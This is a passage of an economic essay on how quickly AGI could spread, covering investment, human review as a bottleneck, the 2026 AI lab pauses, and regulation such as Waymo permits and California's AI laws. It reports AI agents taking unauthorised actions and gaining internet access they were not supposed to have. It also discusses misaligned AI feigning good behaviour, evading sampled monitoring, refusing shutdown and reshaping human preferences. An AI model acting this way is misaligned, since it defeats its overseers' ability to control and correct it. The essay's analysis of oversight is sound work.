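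Finance would limit construction in less favourable conditions. One is that AI equipment costs several years of a worker's wages and may be obsolete before it has paid for itself. Another is that investors have to spend the money long before they earn any income, which is why Amodei would not order a trillion dollars' worth of compute based on a forecast. Competition can also discourage investors, because even if the first robot bakery earns a fortune, the thousandth will earn very little, and each investor has to guess how many others are building.

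Doubt is probably the most important of these until AGI exists. Investors who think automation may stop at 30% of tasks won't pay for factories that are profitable only if it reaches 100%. Once AGI was visibly doing people's jobs, that doubt would shrink, and investors would probably provide the money within months. But the power plants they hadn't been willing to fund earlier would still take years to build.

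Lenders and investors could also refuse for reasons other than profit, so finance is one area where people would still make decisions. But as with the founders of new firms, a few willing investors may be enough. If a robot factory earned 30% a year on its capital, even a small group of investors could multiply their money nearly fourteenfold in ten years by reinvesting all the earnings.

### War production and China's boom

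The United States expanded some industries very quickly during the Second World War. It built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year on average. The whole economy grew by 17 to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943.

Aircraft production in the Second World War is a good precedent for robots, because both start as a small part of the economy and can take over factories, workers and materials from other industries. American car makers stopped making cars and built bombers. But this works only until the other industries have no more resources to spare, and aircraft production rose much more slowly after 1943. America also began with about one worker in seven unemployed and a government that could ration consumption. AGI would provide the spare labour, but not the power to ration consumption.

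China's growth lasted much longer. It invested more than 40% of its output in most years from 2004, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%. They argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, and that AI could help build the factories. But China was copying existing technology and could buy machines from other countries. If the whole world were automating at once, it would have to make all its own machines.

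China's electricity generation roughly doubled between 2000 and 2006. In Binder's simulation, the first doubling takes four years, which is faster but not dramatically so. The second takes two years, which no large country has ever achieved. Robots might manage it because, unlike China's builders, they wouldn't need to sleep or learn a trade, but there is no historical evidence that they could.

The worked example gives a similar result with more cautious assumptions. If AI labour costs $18,000 per worker-equivalent, the elasticity is one half, and people invest 40% of output, as China has, the economy grows by about 20% a year. If equipment also takes one to three years to start working, growth falls to 12–16%, and the economy doubles every four to six years. That would be faster than China's boom and would transform a country within a generation. But most existing houses, roads and factories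 would still be in use ten years after AGI arrived, even if nobody had hesitated to adopt it.

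## How does the answer depend on whether AI does what people want?

People might have good reason to hesitate to adopt AGI, because an AGI that can do every economically relevant task could still use that ability for something nobody asked for. An accountant, for example, can be excellent at keeping books and still steal from clients.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its legitimate owners and users intend. The argument that AGI need not wait for firms to adopt it depends on the assumption that firms or their rivals would gain by using AGI, which takes alignment for granted. An investor gains from 300 AI bookkeepers only if they don't take the clients' money. The investor also has to believe that they won't, and people might not be able to tell that an AI is aligned even when it is.

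### Handing over a whole firm

Suppose AGI is aligned and everybody has good evidence that it is. An investor could tell it to run an accountancy firm, reinvest the profits and open more firms wherever they would be profitable. The AI would choose the towns, rent the compute and set the prices. A bakery owner could let her own AI assistant pick an accountant, so two AI systems might agree on a contract that neither person had read. Each person would still have made one decision, which was to let AI make thousands of others.

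Managers' doubts would hardly slow such an economy, though a shortage of chips or a legal ban still could. People would also keep some control, since an aligned AI would stop when its owner told it to and ask when her instructions were unclear. But an AI aligned with its owner may not be good for anyone else. Alexander's list of ways the future could go permanently wrong includes AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values.

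OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. It argues, in a passage that Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Similarly, an owner who can't follow what her firm is doing can't tell which orders to give it, even if it would obey them.

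EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that handing it over would be a "terrible idea". It could happen by accident if many people each made a sensible decision to delegate to AI.

People probably wouldn't have good evidence that AGI was aligned on the day it arrived. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group agreed in *Asterisk* that alignment is unsolved and that AI will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. In the scenario that *My AI Opinions* treats as most likely, AI systems begin to match top human researchers at alignment research in the early 2030s. They develop good tests of whether an AI is deceiving people, though nobody ever completely understands how the systems work. If trust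 grew this way, owners would hand over their firms to AI gradually as the tests improved.

### When people have to check the work

If AGI is aligned but nobody can verify it, its owner can't rule out that it is misaligned, so she has to pay people to check what it does. Both groups in Asterisk recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also warn that an AI can do a task well on average and still behave far worse than any human would in the worst case.

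Human review then becomes a bottleneck task. The largest amount of AI work that people can supervise is:

N = H ÷ r

When AI's work needs human review, the time people have for reviewing limits how much of that work the economy can use. Suppose an hour's worth of AI work takes six minutes to check, so one reviewer can supervise AI doing the work of ten people. If all workers became reviewers, the economy could produce ten times as much as before, and further copies of the AI would add nothing. If only a fifth of them reviewed and the rest kept their old jobs, output would be 2.8 times its old level.

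| Human review per hour's worth of AI work | Maximum output if everybody reviews | Maximum output if a fifth of workers review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 times today's | 1.2 times |
| 6 minutes | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 36 seconds | 100 times | 20.8 times |
| None | No limit from review | No limit from review |

At first, a shortage of chips would matter more than a shortage of human reviewers. The middle estimate for the end of 2026 is enough compute for 64 million worker-equivalents. If each hour of their work took six minutes to review, checking it would take only 6.4 million people. But if the number of worker-equivalents grew sixfold each year, checking their work would take the world's entire workforce after about three and a half years.

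Owners could try to review only a random sample of an AI's work. That is enough if its mistakes are unintentional, but it works much less well if the AI has bad intentions. Suppose a fault spoils 5% of the tax returns that an AI prepares. An accountant who checks 100 returns will find at least one bad one more than 99% of the time, and because all copies of the AI share the fault, the owner can then correct it in every copy. But if the AI meant to steal from one client in 100,000, the same check would miss it 99.9% of the time.

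Other AI systems could also do most of the reviewing. If they passed only one case in fifty to a person, the average human review time per case would fall from six minutes to about seven seconds, and the limit on output would rise from 10 to 500 times today's level. The owner would then have to trust the reviewing AI, whose alignment nobody can verify either. Using another company's model would help a little, since it is less likely to have the same faults.

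A third option is to limit what the AI can do. Everett Lupton, a lawyer cited in UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, points out that a person can't follow every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. He recommends restricted access, detailed logs and an automatic shutdown if the agent behaves unusually. A bookkeeping AI needs much less supervision if it can't move money, but an AI with that limit can't run a firm.

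Review would take much longer for some kinds of work than for others. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in seconds, while it may take five years to learn whether a plan to enter a new market was good. AI would probably spread fastest where its work was easy to check. Review could also get harder as AI improves. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

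Better ways to verify alignment would therefore have direct economic value. Cutting the necessary review from six minutes to 36 seconds would raise the limit on output tenfold, even if the AI were no more capable.

### The pauses of 2026

Doubts about whether AI will do what people want already delayed it in 2026, mostly at the companies that make it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost".

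OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned. This is the clearest case of doubts about alignment delaying deployment, because OpenAI's stated complaint was about the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities.

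Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, having moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay and is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

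Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He still thinks stopping AI development altogether would be "infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. It adds that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, but said the reason was to protect the model from theft. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But a delay to prevent theft doesn't show that Anthropic was worried about what the model itself might do, so it is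 weaker evidence about alignment than OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra.

These delays lasted from 11 days to a few months. In the longest one that *Same Song, New Ticker* mentions, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. All are much shorter than Alexander's median diffusion gap of ten years, but each affected every customer at once, while a cautious law firm delays only its own adoption.

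Delays might be longer for AGI, because more would be at stake. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models took six months to build, a 90-day wait could extend that to up to nine months.

### Using AI without trusting it

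Customers have been less cautious than these announcements suggest. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay to Anthropic's next model did not affect the ones it already sold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress, and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

In October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion that month, so businesses evidently still wanted AI, although some may have switched from OpenAI to a supplier they trusted more.

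*Same Song, New Ticker* describes its author's daily use of coding agents under written rules. One agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters, and the author kept using the agents. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the behaviour of the software company with the "2x mandate", which let nearly a third of its code changes through without human review.

People will probably let AI work unchecked first where mistakes are easy to undo, as in software, where a programmer can usually restore yesterday's version, rather than in surgery. Competition will push them to go further. If an hour's worth of AI work costs $1 and needs six minutes of review by someone who costs $60 an hour, checking it adds $6. A careful firm then pays $7 for work that a careless rival gets for $1. The careful firm would struggle unless customers, insurers or courts made its rival pay for mistakes.

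The table therefore shows limits on how much AI work people could check, and an economy that tolerated more risk could exceed them. If the AI were aligned, firms that were careless about checking would mostly suffer no harm, and others might conclude that the checks had been a waste of money.

### AI that acts without consent

If AGI were misaligned and people noticed, most would refuse to use it, and adoption would matter a great deal. But a misaligned AI might behave well for as long as that helped it get more money and access. It would then spread just as an aligned AI would, through satisfied customers and growing firms. Later it might spend a firm's money on its own aims or refuse to let anyone switch it off. Human adoption would then be irrelevant in a much worse sense, because the AI would no longer need anyone's agreement.

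This requires power as well as ability, so a misaligned AI in a laboratory would first have to take resources or get people to hand them over. The two groups in Asterisk disagree about how well people could prevent this without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI would help manage the risk. The *AI 2027* group agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

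AI could also gain control of resources without breaking any rules. Owners might let AI managers run a company for decades and never intervene. Some governments might let AI systems own property. Economic models of a world after AGI usually leave out this possibility. In them, firms pursue profit because people own them, and people spend the profit on things they want.

Critics of these models ask whether AI systems would own capital, whether they would have aims of their own, and whether their spending should then count as consumption. They also question whether people would keep what they own. Property is often an entry in a database that a government is willing and able to enforce, so a model in which people keep their shares also depends on an assumption about who holds power.

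Human preferences may not be a fixed standard. Parents can often change what a five-year-old wants by pointing out the consequences, and an AI far more capable than adults might do the same to them. It could then satisfy every customer partly by changing what they ask for, which would make it harder to say whether it is doing what people want.

### Who would buy what AI makes?

A common objection to the idea of an AI economy is that people without wages could not buy anything. Firms would then have no customers, so automation would stop.

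Firms could still sell everything they make if workers lost their wages, because other people also receive income. Suppose an economy produces $90 of goods, and workers receive $60 of the income while the owners of firms and equipment receive $30. If AI takes over all the work and output stays the same, the owners receive the whole $90. If they spend $40 on themselves and $50 on chips and factories, all the output is still sold. A government could also tax the owners and give the money to people who had lost their wages.

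The objection is partly right. If owners left much of their money idle, firms would sell less than they could make and the economy would slump. Workers who owned nothing and received no help would be destitute, however large the economy became. Production would also change, because firms make what people with money want. Bakeries that sold to wage earners might close while factories making robots expanded.

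The owners' aims therefore determine both what the economy produces and how fast it grows. In the worked example with $180,000 of equipment per worker-equivalent, people who saved a quarter of their income would grow their capital by about 4% a year. An AI that wanted only to expand could reinvest everything and grow its capital by about 32% a year.

If that AI began with 1% of all capital, it would hold half after roughly 20 years. Human owners could keep up only by consuming nothing, and then they would get no benefit from their capital. An economy could therefore grow very fast without people becoming better off. A different AI might not pursue growth, so an economy with misaligned AI could also grow slowly.

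### When could people no longer stop it?

*My AI Opinions* defines the point of no return as the time after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the economy and government that people could no longer work together to change course.

Alexander gives a 25% chance that the point of no return will come less than three years after AGI (in his weaker sense), a 50% chance that it will take less than ten and a 75% chance that it will take less than fifty. The first two figures match his odds for the diffusion gap, partly because he thinks the point of no return probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a much stronger AI that has spread to some unknown extent. The stronger kind could advance technology by a century in a year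 if it had its own factories and laboratories. He calls these figures a hand-wavy attempt to combine his other estimates.

He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity, given how much AI companies now do about safety. He would put the chance at 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encouraged.

Wide use would make AI harder to stop even if it never resisted. In the example based on Restrepo's model, switching AI off would cut output by half at first, and by 90% once compute had grown. By then, many people would also have forgotten how to do the work AI had taken over, or never have learned it.

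Slow adoption could therefore give people time to find out whether AI is aligned. Alexander expects people to be very slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, starting with small parts and fixing every error before going further. But he thinks AI might become superintelligent in a laboratory before it has spread that far, and might be persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. Caution in hospitals and power companies would then offer little protection, and the outcome would depend on the decisions of a few AI companies.

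If wide use is necessary, a company that refuses to hand over its work to AI helps everybody, including its competitors, keep the ability to switch AI off. But the company alone bears the cost of refusing, in lost customers and higher wages. Firms deciding separately would therefore adopt AI faster than they would if they could decide together.

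## Could law and politics keep adoption a human decision?

Law lets firms decide on adoption together, because no firm gains by rushing when the law makes the whole industry wait. It can also stop AI-run firms, which need licences just as existing firms do.

### Who has to say yes, and how often

How much a rule slows AI depends largely on how often it requires a person's approval. Once a regulator has approved a medical device, the maker can sell a million copies. But if a doctor has to approve each treatment, the number of doctors limits the number of treatments, however good the AI becomes.

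When work requires an occupational licence, a person usually has to be involved each time it is done. Between about a fifth and just over a quarter of American workers need a government licence, depending on the estimate. The share is highest in health care, law and teaching, so licensing would slow AI adoption most in those fields. It would hardly affect programming or marketing.

Suppose the law reserved a quarter of all tasks for people and AI could do unlimited amounts of the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, output could reach four times today's level if everybody stayed in their jobs, and sixteen times if everybody moved into the reserved work. Licensing would probably limit output less than this, because a licence can cover only some of the tasks in a job. For example, pharmacists need a licence to dispense medicines but not to order stock. AI could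 also do most of the licensed work, with a person checking it and signing.

Company law requires much less. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only humans to be directors, and every British company must have at least one human director. The founder of an AI-run accountancy firm could be its only director and leave all the work to the AI. A court might hold her responsible if she ignored obvious trouble, but she could still direct fifty such firms.

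Since nobody can sue the AI, her firm would be liable for its mistakes and would want insurance. The law requires insurance for some activities, such as running taxis. Insurers can block a use of AI without a political vote by refusing to cover it. But unlike most regulators, an insurer has competitors, and one of them may cover the same use at a higher price.

Robot factories and data centres also need a site and a power supply. A council or utility that refuses can stop a project in one place, though a neighbouring county may accept it.

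### Six years of driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has dealt with most of these rules. On 8 October 2020 it began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo (2020) reported that a small group of early riders had by then been taking driverless trips for a year. At least some places had legalised self-driving cars long before the cars were ready. Nevada did so in June 2011, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026).

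| Place | Driverless rides for paying customers | Time after Phoenix | Main reasons for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | None | The technology |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | 2 years 10 months | Permits, and harder streets |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | More than 3 years | Mostly Waymo's own expansion plans, then a permit |
| Washington, DC | Not yet | More than 6 years | No law allowing them |
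| New York State and Massachusetts | Not yet | More than 6 years | No law allowing them, and perhaps winter weather |

In California, Waymo needed permits from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* shows that the commission created permits for paid rides in November 2020, six weeks after the Phoenix opening. Waymo could charge for rides with a safety driver from February 2022 and offer free driverless rides from November 2022, but it could not charge for driverless rides until August 2023. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the commissioners approved this last step by three votes to one, despite repeated calls from San Francisco officials to slow down.

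The nine months between free and paid driverless rides were almost entirely due to regulation, since Waymo already had permission to carry people with nobody at the wheel. The earlier wait is harder to attribute to regulation, because San Francisco also has steeper hills and denser traffic than the Phoenix suburbs. Regulation therefore delayed Waymo in San Francisco by between nine months and two years and ten months. CPUC (2024) approved the next permit, for expansion to Los Angeles, only six weeks after Waymo asked, although the city's transport department was among those that protested.

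Arizona placed few regulatory obstacles in Waymo's way, so Phoenix gives some idea of how fast the company could grow without regulatory delay, and growth there was slow. Waymo didn't open its service between the airport and downtown to the public until December 2022 (Waymo 2022). In May 2024 the company was giving only about 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, a number that has since passed 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The slow start had more to do with the technology and the cost of expanding than with permits.

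Capital is still a limit. Waymo had about 3,900 cars in mid-2026, so each averaged about 18 rides a day. Ten times as many rides would take nearly 40,000 cars, unless Waymo used each one more efficiently. It has room to do so, since Hubbard (2026) finds in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

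Some delays don't fit any of these categories. Waymo's customers still can't order a ride to or from Los Angeles airport. Airport officials said they would admit the cars once a new passenger train was running. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that the train is years late and won't open before February 2027.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years. He doesn't explain the figure, but it is reasonable as a rough national average. The delay was close to zero in Phoenix, at most three years in San Francisco, and more than five in places that still haven't legalised the service. He blames regulation for much of the chance that AI's diffusion gap will exceed three years, and for almost all of the chance that it will exceed ten. Waymo's experience supports both claims,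 since slow permits delayed it by months or a few years, while the states that refuse to allow the service have set no end date.

### When the objection is about jobs

Alexander expects AI to win over regulators by first doing well in jobs that need no approval. Waymo now has a long record and has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, but several governments still turned against driverless taxis in 2026.

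In February, New York's governor dropped a plan to legalise driverless cars after opposition from labour unions and others. Waymo has since campaigned to revive the idea (Streetsblog Empire State, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Massachusetts abandoned a similar provision under pressure from a union that represents 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In November, a committee of Washington, DC's council killed a bill that would have allowed up to 200 driverless cars per company from 2028. The bill's opponents said they weren't against the technology but didn't want to rush (Fox 5 DC, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

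A proposal in Minneapolis goes further and would require a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, to be within reach of the controls at all times. Its sponsor told a local newspaper that it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers' jobs, according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*. A ride would then cost more than one in an ordinary taxi, because the customer would pay for both the driver and the self-driving equipment.

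A good track record can resolve objections about safety but not objections about jobs, which it may even strengthen, since a better driverless taxi threatens more drivers. AGI would give workers in almost every occupation the same reason to object at about the same time. So Alexander's expectation is more plausible for products like diagnostic tools, which regulators judge mainly on whether they work, than for AI that replaces whole jobs.

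### What the laws of 2026 require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a set of AI laws on 30 September 2026. The best known is the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027 and forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, for instance by using personnel files or interviews. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the act doesn't define "primarily".

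The act governs how an employer decides to fire someone but doesn't restrict the reasons, so a manager could still dismiss a whole department and give its work to AI. Reviewing the decisions would also take little time. If a company of 10,000 people fires or disciplines 300 a year and a reviewer spends two hours on each case, the reviews take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. An AI-run firm with no human staff would have no employees for the act to protect.

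Another of the new laws deals with replacement directly but only requires employers to disclose it. From January 2027, when AI causes a mass layoff, employers must list the affected jobs in the notice they already have to give and state at the top that it is "for a technology displacement". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes this and the other workplace laws.

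Rules for the professions could have a bigger effect. California also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers are not allowed to fully hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. These rules keep a person involved in every case, and how much they slow AI will depend on how long each check takes.

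The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants, assess people for credit or control parts of the power grid. Whoever runs such a system must assign its oversight to competent people who are able to override or stop it. The act doesn't generally require them to approve each decision, so a small team might oversee a system that makes thousands a day. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

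### The pause in Texas

A government that wants to slow AI can refuse to connect data centres to the power grid instead of regulating every use of AI. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to audit the data centres waiting to join the state's main power grid and to connect no more until they had finished. Large power users had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

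Many of these projects will never be built. In September, the grid operator put 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts of demand, in its top tier. Even those projects would need more than twice the power that AI data centres worldwide could draw in late 2025.

A second freeze, on environmental permits, began in September and ended in mid-November. As of 28 November there was no public sign that grid approvals had resumed, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, although some reports took the end of the permit freeze to mean that the whole pause was over. A permit to build is of little use to a data centre without power. The operator's reports are due on 10 December. A new pause may then replace this one, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy,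 water usage* (2026).

Developers can avoid the Texas pause by building in other states. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), the pause also may not cover about 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own electricity. A Texas moratorium would therefore raise the cost of compute and delay some of it, while a national one could limit how much work AI did across the country.

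### Would competition wear the rules down?

A common argument against relying on law is that no government can keep AI out for long while others allow it. The director of a Washington business group applied this argument to driverless taxis, warning that Maryland or Virginia would allow them first if the city didn't. The AI Futures Project makes a broader version of the argument when it claims that the boldest users set the pace of adoption.

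In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both create special economic zones where AI can build up a robot economy without the usual bureaucracy. A zone needs agreement from only one government and perhaps a few landowners, and hospitals, schools and taxi drivers elsewhere can keep their rules. China did something similar in 1980, when it opened the Shenzhen zone to foreign investment years before it allowed such freedom in most of the country.

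The zones in *AI 2027* are fictional, but the competitive pressure behind them could be real. If one country allowed AGI and grew by 20% a year while an equally rich rival grew by 3%, the first economy would be about 4.6 times as large after ten years. That country could then spend far more on its armed forces, which few governments would ignore.

Competition between states, like competition between bold and cautious firms, matters only where customers can switch. If Massachusetts banned its furniture makers from designing with AI, makers in Ohio could still do so and sell to Boston. But a passenger in Boston can't take a taxi ride in Phoenix instead, so Massachusetts loses little business by keeping driverless taxis out. Care homes, schools and building sites are more like taxis. Telemedicine falls in between, because a doctor in another state could treat a patient by video but generally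 needs a licence from the patient's state.

Firms can also fight rules through politics. Newsom vetoed a broader version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, after business groups lobbied against it. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that it covered "even the most innocuous tools". He signed the narrower act a year later, so opposition weakened and delayed the restriction but did not prevent it. Higher levels of government can also overrule local ones, as California did when it let Waymo charge fares in San Francisco.

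Texas shows that competition between states has limits too. The state had welcomed data centres and had the country's fastest-growing market for them, but it stopped connecting them when residents worried about power bills and water. The county board in Loudoun, Virginia, another major data-centre hub, voted to pause new applications in September 2026, according to a headline on the page of DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Both places had done more than most to attract the industry, so their voters had more to object to.

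### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Costly restrictions can last for decades. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for 75 years, while self-service became normal almost everywhere else. The ban cost each driver little, so few people cared enough to fight it.

Rejecting nuclear power is a more expensive example. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was only part of the reason, since reactors were expensive to build and coal and gas were cheap. But Germany closed its last three working reactors in April 2023, even though the war in Ukraine had caused an energy crisis a year earlier. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power, but this didn't change German policy.

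AGI could be worth far more than reactors, so keeping it out would cost far more, and voters might see neighbouring countries getting rich. But restrictions can last even when they are very costly. Limits on building have kept homes in San Francisco and London extremely expensive for decades, and many tenants spend a third or more of their income on rent. The limits survive largely because homeowners benefit from scarcity and vote locally, while many of the people who would move into new homes live elsewhere and can't vote there.

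Workers threatened by AGI might behave like those homeowners, since most adults under retirement age live mainly on wages. But workers' interests conflict more than homeowners' do. An electrician gains if the law keeps AI out of electrical work and loses if it keeps AI out of medicine, because she then pays more to see a doctor. She might support protection for every occupation, or demand it only for her own. Small groups with a lot to lose have often won such protection, especially when their occupation was already licensed.

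A government could try to compensate workers who lose out instead of protecting their jobs. According to Infobae, Washington's driverless-taxi bill would have charged a fee on every mile driven to help fund the local metro and compensate app drivers. The unions still opposed the bill, and it failed.
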